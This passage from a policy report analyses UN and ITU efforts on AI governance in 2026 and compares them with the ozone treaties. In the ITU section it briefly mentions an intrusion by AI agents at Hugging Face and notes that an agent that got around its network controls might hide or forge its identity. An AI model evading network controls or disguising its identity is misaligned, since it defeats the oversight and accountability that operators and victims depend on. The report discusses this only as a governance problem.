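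The rules are addressed mainly to companies, and Guterres did not explain who would sign or who would check compliance. At the press briefing, an AFP journalist asked whether the pledge was ready for endorsement. Baerbock and Tammsaar both spoke at length about protecting children, but neither said the pledge was ready. On the second day, Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, still described it as a suggestion from the Secretary-General.

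Even so, child safety may be the easiest subject for a first binding agreement on AI. Tammsaar thought governments could put aside their political differences on it. Strickland listed the protection of children among the aims of the American policy framework, and G7 leaders had adopted a declaration on a safer digital space for minors in June. The head of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, announced that the agency was starting to consider a new global instrument on children and AI.

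A government that supports the aim may not support a treaty, especially if it prefers voluntary arrangements with companies. An agreement limited to children would not cover most of the dangers of frontier AI. But its rule on testing before release could set a useful precedent, because developers would have to show that a product is safe before selling it.

### What the co-chairs' summary is worth

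The co-chairs published their summary about two months after the meeting, drawing on the submissions and discussions. No government negotiated or approved the text, and it is not binding. López had told journalists on the first day to expect this kind of outcome, and said the summary and the Panel's report would be the basis for the common understandings states are to seek in 2027.

The co-chairs observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. For each one, a speaker in Geneva had asked for something stronger.

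| Area of convergence | A stronger request from the meeting |
|---|---|
| AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity, not access alone | Guterres: "common baselines for frontier systems" |
| Divides in computing power, data and skills call for investment, cooperation and "access to relevant technologies and resources" | G-77: technology transfer and new financing |
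| Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life | Guterres: safety tests before any child can use a system |
| Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" | China: the UN as the primary channel; Austria: a binding framework |

The wording looks designed to avoid objections. "Access to relevant technologies" could mean a gift, a licence or an ordinary sale, so the G-77 and the United States can both accept it. A "convening platform" is a place to meet, much less than the central role China and its partners want for the UN. The four areas include no deadlines or sums of money, and nothing about a treaty, frontier AI or limits on what developers may build.

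The points of convergence are weak evidence of agreement because the co-chairs judged for themselves what counted as convergence. Governments did not negotiate the text, which would have taken far more than two days, so a government that dislikes a sentence can say it never accepted it. If the United States did not object to a sentence, for example, that would not mean it agreed.

The summary is more useful as a list of subjects that delegates can discuss without immediately quarrelling. It includes interoperability and the protection of children, and either could become a topic for negotiations. Common tests for frontier AI are not among the four areas, although Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired the discussion on safe AI, reported a call for a shared minimum baseline and independent testing. A state that wants a treaty on frontier AI will have to put the subject back on the agenda itself.

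### How people judged the meeting

The Dialogue has been praised most for letting every UN member attend and speak on the same terms, at least in principle, and for giving delegates a single scientific report to start from. Experts and officials who met later in July under the auspices of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, largely took an optimistic view of it, according to Tanner and colleagues. More than one called Geneva the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance. Several also thought that the Panel's report had helped the UN move beyond capacity-building into safety.

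Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a comment from a London think tank, was more cautious. It concluded that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China but can help other countries make their rules compatible, starting with shared terms, comparable risk categories and a common way to report incidents. The comment mistakenly treats a "Dialogue of Dialogues" as a proposal that came out of the meeting, when in the programme it was only the title of the last plenary, but its practical advice does not depend on this. Making rules compatible could produce definitions and reporting forms that treaty negotiators later borrow, though it would not give them a reason to agree on limits.

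Others at the Brookings discussion found the talk in Geneva abstract and the path ahead unclear, particularly with a new Secretary-General due to take over. The transcripts largely support this assessment. Most ministers used their three minutes to describe their national strategies and call for cooperation, and they had no time to answer one another. The Dialogue had no decisions to make, although India's minister called it "a deciding forum".

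Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that López told journalists in April that the process should produce tangible outcomes. Apart from the summary, the main product was an online partnership hub where governments and organisations can list projects already under way. That is a small result for six months of consultations. But the governments that wrote the resolution had asked only for a summary from the first meeting, so the lack of a decision reflects their caution more than any failure by the co-chairs.

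Tallinn raised a more basic problem with the timetable. He said AI was changing every quarter and would soon change every month, so governance that worked on a yearly cycle would fall behind.

Civil society groups also complained about who was missing. Linda Bonyo, a Kenyan lawyer who co-chaired the discussion on human rights, told the final plenary that visa refusals had kept some people away, and named two of them. She said the average African participant had spent €2,500 to attend, while some others had paid €200, but gave no source for either figure. AI workers, such as the people who label training data, were missing from her session. In another session, Luisa Franco Machado, who runs a youth organisation, asked everyone aged 30 or younger to stand, and counted perhaps 10 or 15 people.

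Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes a separate meeting that 180 campaigners, officials and researchers held in Geneva the day after the Dialogue. Participants in one session wanted the Dialogue's organisers to be more open about how they set the agenda and used the submissions. They also asked for more than symbolic participation by the communities that AI affects, and for concrete commitments before the next Dialogue, including red lines and a principle that AI systems must remain controllable.

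## The International Telecommunication Union: AI standards and a contested mandate

As the Dialogue ended in Geneva on 7 July 2026, the larger AI for Good summit was starting in the same conference centre. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has run these summits since 2017. According to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026), more than 12,000 people from 177 countries attended that week's summit and a parallel forum on digital development.

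Unlike the Advisory Body, the Panel and the Dialogue, ITU has its own treaties and regular conferences at which governments can revise them. A government that wanted an AI treaty could therefore try to start one at ITU without going through the General Assembly. In 2012 ITU's members tried something similar with the internet, and most Western governments refused to sign the resulting treaty.

### Treaties, resolutions and standards

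Governments founded ITU in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks. It now has three sectors, which deal with radio, technical standards and help for developing countries. Companies, universities and non-profit groups can join a sector and help write its standards. Only governments can vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference, which governs the whole organisation and meets every four years. A council of 48 states oversees ITU between conferences.

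ITU's members produce five kinds of text, with very different legal effects.

| Text | Who adopts it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution and Convention | Plenipotentiary Conference | Treaties that set out ITU's purposes and structure |
| Radio Regulations | World radio conferences, every three or four years | Treaty on the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits |
| International Telecommunication Regulations | A world conference called for the purpose, last held in 2012 | Treaty on telephone and data services between countries |
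| Plenipotentiary resolutions | Plenipotentiary Conference | Direct ITU's work but do not bind governments |
| Recommendations | Mostly study groups of governments and companies | Voluntary technical standards |

The Plenipotentiary Conference can amend the ITU's Constitution and Convention. Governments should submit amendments at least eight months before the conference. An amendment to the Constitution needs the approval of two-thirds of the accredited delegations, and one to the Convention needs more than half. Once approved, either kind of amendment binds only the states that ratify it. In principle, governments could use this procedure to add a chapter on AI.

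The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet, expected no changes to either treaty in 2026 (*Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026*, 2026). In March, American officials asked delegates to leave both texts exactly as they were (United States, *Proposals for the work of the Conference*, 2026). They argued that governments could change the ITU's policies more efficiently by revising its resolutions, and in November they tried to do this with the resolution on AI.

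ITU's standards become binding only when somebody with authority adopts them. A parliament can cite a standard in a law, a regulator can make it a condition of a licence, and a buyer can write it into a contract. An ITU presentation on AI governance describes standards as becoming "quasi-mandatory" through public purchasing and market access. A company may then have little choice but to comply, even if its government has not ratified any agreement.

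### How a proposal becomes a standard

A standard starts when a member, often a company or a government institute, sends a written proposal to a study group, a standing committee of experts in one technical field. The group appoints an editor, who revises the draft over several meetings as other members comment. When the group is satisfied, ITU's staff post the text for a four-week "last call". If nobody makes a substantive objection, ITU approves the standard. If somebody does, the experts try to resolve it and may post the text again.

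ITU has a slower procedure for standards with policy or regulatory consequences. Its staff first consult all the member states, and at least 70 per cent of those that reply must agree to go ahead. At the final meeting, a single government can still block approval. A standard that defined when an AI model was too dangerous to release would almost certainly have to follow this procedure.

ITU's most ambitious AI standard so far, F.748.44, covers benchmarks for foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many uses. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that ITU adopted the standard in March 2025 and that its backers call it the first international standard of its kind.

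Testing models against the standard requires a testing system, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed research institute, is leading the work to build one. Supporters of the planned system describe it as global public infrastructure, and in July 2026 they launched an international initiative at the AI for Good summit to develop it jointly. The launch came 16 months after ITU adopted the standard, which is a long time in this field.

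Chinese organisations are also prominent in ITU's newer work. At the same summit, ITU set up a Chinese-led focus group on embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines. Focus groups do early research but cannot approve standards. ITU (2026) announced on 9 July that a second group will work on ways to identify AI agents and keep their behaviour accountable. Its backers include Huawei, China Mobile, the French defence and technology company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments.

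Arnaud Taddei of the American chip and software company Broadcom, who chairs ITU's study group on security, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer knew what ITU was. He said of his colleagues in China that "they have planned it". The Chinese participants' influence is limited because other members can propose changes and object to a text before its approval. But a company that sends nobody to the meetings gives up most of that protection. If American developers of frontier AI stay away, an ITU benchmark may measure what Chinese institutes consider important, and the developers would have an easy reason to ignore the results.

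### Resolution 214 and the growth of ITU's AI work

The main political basis for ITU's AI programme is Resolution 214, which governments adopted at the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest. Canada and the United States (2022) proposed a text on AI and telecommunications in a *Draft New Resolution* dated 5 September, three weeks before the conference opened. European governments submitted their own version, and delegates merged the two before the conference closed on 14 October.

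The merged text was modest, which probably helped it pass so quickly. In *Resolution 214* (2022), governments told ITU to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) and to stay "within its mandate and core competencies". They also asked it to share advice with developing countries and to work with other UN agencies on useful applications. The resolution covers the use of AI to make networks more efficient and the networks that AI needs, but contains nothing about AI governance, regulation or safety.

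Two years later the United States again helped expand this work. In another *Draft New Resolution*, Australia, Canada and the United States (2024) proposed that ITU's standards assembly in New Delhi adopt a resolution on AI standards, and they listed an American diplomat as the contact. The assembly agreed on eight new resolutions, including one on AI, and ITU's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* (2024) presented AI as one of the organization's priorities for the next four years. In 2025 Egypt proposed another resolution, on technical help with AI for developing countries. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that delegates adopted it at ITU's development conference in Azerbaijan after more than ten days of talks.

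By March 2026 ITU's staff had counted over 100 AI activities across the organisation. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, including texts still in development. Most of the examples concern ITU's traditional business. Study groups work on AI that manages mobile networks, predicts how radio waves travel, compresses images or assesses call quality. Only a few relate closely to the problems of frontier AI. The security group is developing standards on threats from AI agents, when to trust them and how to manage their identities.

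A common way to identify agents could help the victim of an attack like the intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face trace it to a developer. But this would work best on agents that stay within the system, and an agent that had found a way around its network controls might also hide or forge its identity.

ITU also does work that is hard to describe as telecommunications. It runs a course in which officials draft five-year plans for governing AI in their countries. With UNESCO, it leads a working group that coordinates AI policy among more than 60 UN bodies. It also belongs to the joint secretariat of the Panel and the Dialogue, and it coordinated the Geneva meeting with UNESCO.

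Whether ITU has exceeded its mandate depends on which instructions count. Resolution 214 gives little support to the governance work, but the General Assembly asked for help from across the UN system when it created the Panel and the Dialogue. ITU's staff can cite that request, which came from nearly the same governments that make up ITU's membership. Article 1 of ITU's Constitution, which lists its purposes, is also broad enough to leave the limits of the mandate open to dispute. According to the Internet Society, members have disagreed since the late 1990s about how far ITU should go beyond telephone networks and into the internet.

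### The AI for Good Commission

In July 2026, ITU started a different kind of AI body, the AI for Good Global Commission. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, lead its 44 founding members. ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is vice-chair, and her staff provide the secretariat. The commission first met at the AI for Good summit.

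The list in ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* makes it possible to count who belongs:

| Background | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 27 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Vodafone, ZTE |
| National governments | 8 | Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Singapore, Togo |
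| International organisations | 6 | African Union, ITU, UNESCO, World Trade Organization |
| Business associations and foundations | 3 | GSMA, which represents mobile operators |

Anthropic and Google build frontier AI, and Nvidia designs the chips that many developers use, so the members have better access to technical knowledge than most UN bodies do. But OpenAI, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments are not members, and the only Chinese member is the telecommunications company ZTE. Companies hold more than three times as many seats as governments, whereas a body negotiating a treaty would need more governments than companies.

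The AI for Good Global Commission has no power to make rules. Its *Strategic Overview* describes the Commission's purpose as finding "practical pathways" to strengthen trust, support responsible innovation and increase what people can do. The Commission's subjects include access to data in many languages, the concentration of computing power, and the effects of heavy AI use on young people's judgement. It is meant to complement the Panel and the Dialogue.

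ITU modelled it on the Broadband Commission, which ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010 to promote internet access. Stokel-Walker thinks that precedent shows the limits of voluntary efforts, because a quarter of the world's people are still offline. This is a little harsh, since roughly 70 per cent were offline in 2010. But phone companies were already building networks to sell connections, so it is hard to tell how much the commission added. AI companies have less to gain from promises that slow down their products than phone companies had from expanding access.

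Civil society groups objected that they had no seats. ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026), an open letter from more than 45 organisations and experts, asked for strong representation of campaigners and academics. The Commission members who come closest are a priest who runs a technology foundation and the chair of the B Team, a non-profit group of business leaders. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, said people working with vulnerable groups are often the first to hear about harm from AI. Their absence matters more if governments start to treat the Commission's advice as the view of society at large than it would if the Commission only raised money for training.

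### What ITU's leaders think is possible

Bogdan-Martin told AFP in July 2025 that the world urgently needed a global approach to regulating AI. She warned that a patchwork of approaches could deepen risks and inequalities, according to The Star's *Urgent need for 'global approach' on AI regulation* (2025).

Her deputy, Tomas Lamanauskas, was less hopeful a year later. On a panel at the 2026 summit, he said that truly binding global frameworks for AI were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. Stokel-Walker's account mostly paraphrases him and quotes only his description of what would remain, "national frameworks applied globally". He meant that a large country's rules spread when companies follow them everywhere. Company policies spread the same way, to users who had no say in them.

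Lamanauskas had reason to prefer standards, since ITU produces them. His undated article *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all* argued that legal frameworks change slowly while standards can keep up with private innovation. His remark about treaties still deserves some weight because it was awkward for his employer, a treaty organisation whose head had called for global regulation. But he was judging the politics of July 2026, two months before the Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face intrusion. He also does not speak for ITU's next leadership, as ITU announced that governments had elected Adel Darwish as the new deputy head in November.

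Others at the summit had similar doubts. Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes its own standards, thought a treaty before the 2027 Dialogue would be "difficult". She argued that the most important decisions are made when developers and standards bodies settle how systems work, not in treaty talks. This is true of many everyday questions, such as how two systems exchange data, but it is less convincing for the decision to release a dangerous model, which a company makes by itself and no technical standard can forbid.

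### The 2012 conference in Dubai

The International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs) date from 1988, when state monopolies ran most telephone networks. The treaty dealt mainly with how these monopolies should share the cost of international calls. By 2012, private companies carried much of the traffic, and more and more of it went over the internet. Governments met in Dubai from 3 to 14 December 2012 to update the treaty.

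The most divisive proposals would have extended the treaty to the internet. Russia wanted governments to have equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses, and to regulate it inside their own borders. China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others joined Russia in a longer proposal, but withdrew it during the conference. An association of European phone companies wanted websites that send a lot of data to pay the networks that carry it. The United States and its allies wanted a short treaty that covered telecommunications carriers but not the internet.

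ITU's then Secretary-General, Hamadoun Touré, had promised that delegates would decide by consensus, and they came fairly close. The final text contained only general articles on network security and spam, and stated that the treaty did not cover the content of communications. Delegates moved the most explicit wording about the internet into a separate, non-binding resolution, which stated that all governments should have an equal role in internet governance.

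Consensus broke down on the second-to-last day. African states had proposed a preamble sentence on member states' right of access to international telecommunication services. Western delegations objected, partly because human rights belong to people, not states. Iran asked for a vote, and the sentence passed 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The United States then announced that it would not sign, and others followed.

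Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did so in Dubai, including Russia, China, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and South Korea. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, India, Kenya and every member of the European Union refused or said they had to consult their capitals. The new treaty took effect in 2015 for the states that had joined, while the others kept the 1988 Regulations, and both have been in force since.

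The refusals had no obvious effect on the internet. Its standards still came from bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, in which engineers and companies take part directly. The countries that stayed out lost little, because their networks exchanged traffic under commercial contracts and did not need a new treaty. At ITU, expert groups reviewed the Regulations several times, but governments could not agree whether to revise them.

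Dubai is a warning for AI because the majority got the treaty text it wanted but very little else. The United States, where most of the large internet companies were based, did not join, and the treaty could not reach those companies without American help. The United States objected less to the mild clauses on spam and security than to who would be in charge. American officials feared that even soft wording would make ITU a place where governments could later demand more. They have made much the same objection to the Panel.

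In 2012, opponents could argue that a treaty would damage the working institutions that already ran the internet. Frontier AI has no equivalent institutions, which may help AI negotiators. Opponents of an AI treaty can still argue that governments would make things worse, but they can't point to a long record of successful self-management.

### The American proposal for Doha

Governments met for the next Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, Qatar, from 9 to 27 November 2026. A week before it opened, Anthony Rutkowski, a telecommunications consultant, drew attention to an American proposal on Resolution 214 among the 287 documents that governments had submitted. According to his article, CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, the proposal would have made three changes:

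- replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"
- remove references to concerns that member states share
- prohibit ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics

"Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Taken literally, the first change would have turned a resolution about managing phone networks into one about systems that ITU doesn't work on. The ban would have had more practical effect. It could have ended the course for officials who write national AI plans. It could also have made it hard for ITU to stay in the secretariat of the Dialogue, since that meeting has AI governance in its name. The General Assembly could not have overruled the ban, because ITU answers to its own members.

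The United States had helped to write the original resolution four years earlier, under President Biden. The 2026 proposal fits the position of the Trump administration, which in February had called the Panel an overreach and in July argued for voluntary cooperation with companies. American diplomats did not need to amend a treaty or win a ratification vote, because a resolution takes effect when the conference adopts it. The conference can therefore use a resolution to quickly start or stop an agency's work.

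There was a respectable argument for part of the proposal, since the 2022 text had never asked ITU to work on AI governance and several other UN bodies were already doing so. The European Union also wanted ITU to stay within its mandate and avoid duplication. But in *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), the Council of the European Union supported ITU's work with other UN agencies on "trustworthy and human-centric" AI. This position is closer to the 2022 resolution, with "trustworthy" and "human-centric" added. The Internet Society similarly supported AI studies that kept to ITU's technical work.

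Five other proposals competed with the American one. They came from African states, European states, Arab states, Australia, and China with India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski called them modest. He opposed the American text, so he had some reason to make the alternatives look moderate, but the EU's published position supports his description of at least the European one. No bloc appears to have asked for ITU to become an AI regulator. The Americans were therefore trying to rule out a role that few governments had proposed for ITU, although they may have seen its work with the Dialogue as a first step toward that role.

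### The Regulations again

Delegates in Doha also had to decide what to do about the Regulations, the treaty that had divided them in Dubai. Resolution 146 sets out how ITU reviews the treaty, and an expert group had just finished another review. Some governments wanted new negotiations, and others wanted to end the reviews. On 7 November, two days before the conference opened and well after the normal deadline, a group of African countries submitted its own amendment to the review process, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*.

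The European Union opposed both a new world conference and any substantive revision. The Internet Society feared a repeat of 2012 and an opening for treaty rules on matters that engineers and companies now settle themselves. Supporters of a revision can reply that the treaty comes from the era of state telephone monopolies and is out of date. Countries that depend on foreign networks and platforms have few other forums where they can raise the subject with every government.

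This dispute affects AI indirectly. A new conference on the Regulations would be the most obvious place at ITU to propose binding rules on cross-border AI services. But it would start with the old dispute over the internet unresolved and states divided between two versions of the treaty. That would make it a very poor starting point for a government that wanted the United States to join an AI agreement.

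### What governments agreed in Doha

Of ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the document that collects the conference's decisions. These figures come from ITU's closing announcement, as reported in CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The signatories made up 88 per cent of the states attending, compared with 62 per cent in Dubai. But this comparison makes Doha look better than it should, because delegates in Dubai were signing a revised treaty, while those in Doha were mainly approving plans and resolutions for ITU itself. The 21 states that attended without signing may have objected to something, or their delegates may have lacked authority to sign or left early.

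*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the priorities governments agreed on. For AI, they want ITU to promote secure and interoperable use, support international standards and best practices, and help developing countries build skills. They also agreed on work to protect submarine cables, connect people who are offline and keep children safe online. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes this as an expansion of ITU's AI work and notes that delegates adopted its first resolution on lunar exploration.

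The announcement does not mention AI governance, regulation or ethics. This could mean that the United States succeeded, or that ITU's staff left a contentious subject out of a press release. The list refers to "AI technologies", so the other delegations probably did not accept "super intelligence" as a general replacement. ITU could expand its standards and training with or without a ban on governance work.

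The wording of the provisional Final Acts would settle the matter, but ITU posted them on 27 November for authorised users only and had not made them public by early December. The closing announcement did not explain how delegates had resolved the dispute over the Regulations. Such limited disclosure of a decision about its own powers is odd for an organisation that wants to help make AI "trustworthy". Governments can read the text, but the researchers and campaigners who might have to work with ITU on AI cannot yet tell what ITU may do.

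Money will also limit the expansion. ITU's staff had asked for additional AI funding in the spring, while the European Union wanted no increase in members' basic contributions, even for inflation. New AI work will then depend on donors or on cuts elsewhere. But the leadership has strong support from governments, which re-elected Bogdan-Martin, an American, with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*).

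### Could ITU write the technical annexes?

An AI agreement could set out its main duties in a short treaty and put the technical details in annexes, which governments could update more easily. For example, the treaty might require developers to report serious incidents, while an annex defined an incident and set the format of the report. ITU could draft such an annex without leading the negotiations if the treaty's members asked it to.

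ITU already has a good model in the Radio Regulations. Governments have written some of ITU's voluntary radio standards into that treaty by reference, which makes them binding. Engineers do the technical work over several years, and governments then decide at a world radio conference. The next conference is due at the end of 2027. American and Chinese delegations both take part, because every country needs usable frequencies.

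The comparison has a weakness, however, because most governments follow the radio rules to avoid interference that would hurt their own users too, whereas a limit on frontier AI would require a developer to give up an advantage while a rival may be cheating. Even with radio, some states break the rules when they see a military benefit. Before Doha, the European Union complained about harmful interference with satellite navigation, which endangers aircraft and ships, and wanted ITU to help more. ITU can offer technical help and a place to complain, but it cannot punish a state that jams the signals.

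ITU would be best suited to annexes on subjects close to its existing work, including common terms, formats for incident reports, secure communication between AI agents, and ways to identify those agents. Its study groups have experts in these fields, and companies and governments already attend. The standards would be useful even without a treaty, since national regulators could individually adopt them.

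The ITU is a poor choice for deciding which abilities make a model too dangerous, or how to verify that a developer has stopped training one. Those tasks need people who have tested frontier systems and seen confidential results, most of whom work for the companies or for government institutes. The ITU's procedures are also too slow. A file format can be updated every few years without much harm, but a list of dangerous abilities might be out of date before the last call ended. Under the slower procedure for regulatory standards, one government could also block an update indefinitely.

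A treaty's members could work around some of this. They could have a separate group of testers set the thresholds and leave only the formats and protocols to ITU. They could also ask ITU to work with the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which already cooperate with it on AI. American companies may be more comfortable with those two bodies, since governments do not run either one.

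Whether ITU may do even this much depends on the text from Doha. If the American ban passed, an annex to an AI treaty would look very much like work in support of AI regulation, and ITU would have to refuse the work or describe it differently. The next Plenipotentiary Conference that could lift the ban is due in 2030. Without a ban, ITU could start on incident formats and agent identity now under its existing resolutions.

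## Two treaties that grew out of UN science: ozone and climate

UN bodies assessed the science of ozone loss and climate change before governments wrote treaties on either, and supporters of the AI Panel hope it will start a similar process. In both earlier cases, though, governments had to decide separately to open treaty talks. They agreed on binding limits ten years after the UN set up its ozone committee and nine years after it set up its climate panel.

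### From an ozone committee to a convention without limits

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer.

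On 25 May 1977 the member states on the governing council of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer. Its members represented countries with large research programmes, other UN agencies and non-governmental groups, according to *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*, a history from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Progress was slow. UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40* reports that estimates of future ozone loss varied widely from year to year, and that critics used this uncertainty to cast doubt on the whole hypothesis.

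On 26 May 1981 the governing council created a separate working group of legal and technical experts to prepare a convention, and invited the science committee to contribute. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) shows that Finland, Norway and Sweden submitted the first draft in January 1982. The group revised the text five times over seven meetings, and experts from 50 states attended at least one session.

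The Nordic countries also wanted an annex to limit CFCs, but the large producers could not agree on how. The United States, which had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, wanted countries to choose from several kinds of limit. The European Economic Community (EEC) wanted a single cap on production capacity. The American expert objected that this cap was so far above current production that irreparable damage might occur before it had any effect.

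Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985 without any limits on CFCs. They promised to exchange information and cooperate on research and monitoring, and left controls to later agreements called protocols. Twenty states signed the convention at the time.

### What Mostafa Tolba did

Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian scientist, led UNEP from 1975 to 1992. Talks on a CFC protocol began in December 1986, and by the second round European and American delegates had quite different predictions of ozone loss. Tolba worried that governments would use the scientific debate as an excuse to do nothing.

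UNEP therefore brought the leading ozone modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, on 9 and 10 April 1987. Each ran their own model on the same nine scenarios, which ranged from moderate to severe limits on CFCs. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), the results were very similar, and most differences between models were smaller than the margin of error within each. The modellers predicted that a true worldwide freeze on emissions would keep ozone loss below 2 per cent by 2050. Less than three weeks later, Tolba told negotiators that nobody could oppose regulation any longer on the ground that scientists disagreed. Japan's delegate complained that his country had not been invited to Würzburg.

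Tolba then proposed a freeze in 1990, followed by cuts that would end production by 2000. He also met privately with the heads of a few delegations, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. Negroponte (1987) reported in *Ozone Protection Negotiations*, a State Department memo, that this group produced a draft with a freeze, a 20 per cent cut and a possible further cut of 30 per cent. None of the delegations formally accepted the draft, but most of its structure survived.

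A footnote in UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987) records that Tolba himself inserted all the figures in the article on control measures, after consultations in Brussels. The Panel's co-chairs are unlikely to do the same, since their mandate forbids recommendations. Tolba was useful because major governments wanted him to take this role. American officials had urged him in February to become personally involved, and thanked him in May for doing so.

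### How the United States came to support limits

The United States and the EEC each consumed about 30 per cent of the world's CFCs, and one American company, DuPont, made nearly a quarter of them. A small number of governments and firms could therefore settle most of the problem, provided that officials within the American government agreed on a position.

In early 1987, the Reagan administration was divided over how far to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted large cuts, while the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, and his allies questioned both the science and the cost. The Domestic Policy Council, a White House committee, warned President Reagan that if the treaty talks failed, Congress and the courts might impose cuts on American companies alone. Such cuts would put those companies at a disadvantage to foreign competitors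 and would not protect the ozone layer. American industry therefore had a realistic choice only between a treaty and a domestic rule, which might be stricter.

In May, Reagan's economic advisers estimated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States and bring benefits about 100 times the costs, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents. The figures depended on EPA projections of cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165, so they were far from certain. But the advisers' conclusion carried extra weight with other officials because they had at first been sceptical of regulation. On 24 June, Reagan approved the State Department's main positions and overruled the opponents in his cabinet.

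Historians disagree about how much industry drove the outcome. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that international regulation offered DuPont new and more profitable markets as CFCs were becoming less profitable. But on the day governments adopted the protocol, a DuPont spokeswoman told the press that there was no need for treaty cuts, and that substitutes were five to seven years away and would cost two to five times as much (*46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, Los Angeles Times). The two accounts are compatible, because a company can resist particular cuts and still prefer a worldwide rule to one that binds only its own factories.

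The discovery of a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, published in May 1985, also made the danger easier to believe. Researchers had not yet established its cause, and they released their preliminary findings on 30 September 1987, two weeks after governments adopted the treaty.

### The Montreal Protocol and its entry-into-force rule

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to freeze the use of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it 20 per cent by 1994 and 50 per cent by 1999. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years to comply. Twenty-four states and the EEC signed in Montreal, and every UN member has since joined.

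Each country multiplied its tonnage of each substance by an estimate of how much ozone that substance destroys, then added the results. In the July draft, CFC-11 had a value of 1.0 and CFC-113 a value of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of CFC-113 counted as 80. This gave governments a common measure for cuts in different chemicals.

Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the treaty could take effect only after at least eleven states or regional organisations, together accounting for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. The July draft had suggested nine ratifications and 60 per cent of production. Sofaer and Negroponte (1987), in *Transmittal to the Senate of the Montreal Protocol*, explained that the rule would share the economic burden fairly, because companies in countries that ratified early would not face limits while most of their competitors were free of them.

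Under a two-thirds rule, a state or group with more than one-third of total consumption can block a treaty by itself. The United States had slightly less, about 30 per cent, so the treaty could have taken effect without it, but only if countries with almost all the remaining consumption had ratified. Sofaer and Negroponte therefore called American and European ratification "in effect a prerequisite". Ratifications met the threshold in time for the treaty to take effect as scheduled on 1 January 1989.

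The negotiators also made it costly to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and later products containing CFCs as well. A country that refused to join could keep making the chemicals but would lose much of its export market.

#### An illustration with AI computing power

The figures below illustrate how the Montreal rule would work in an AI treaty that replaced CFC consumption with computing power. They use the shares the Panel gives for the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025: 75 per cent in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent elsewhere. They are not a forecast or an actual proposal.

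| States that ratify | Combined share | Two-thirds reached? |
|---|---|---|
| All except the United States | 25% | No |
| All except China | 85% | Yes |
| The United States and any ten other states | At least 75% | Yes |

Because the American share is already above two-thirds, the United States could block the treaty alone. It could also bring the treaty into force with ten small countries, even if China and almost every other country refused. American companies would then face limits that their main foreign competitors did not, which is the problem the rule was meant to prevent for CFCs.

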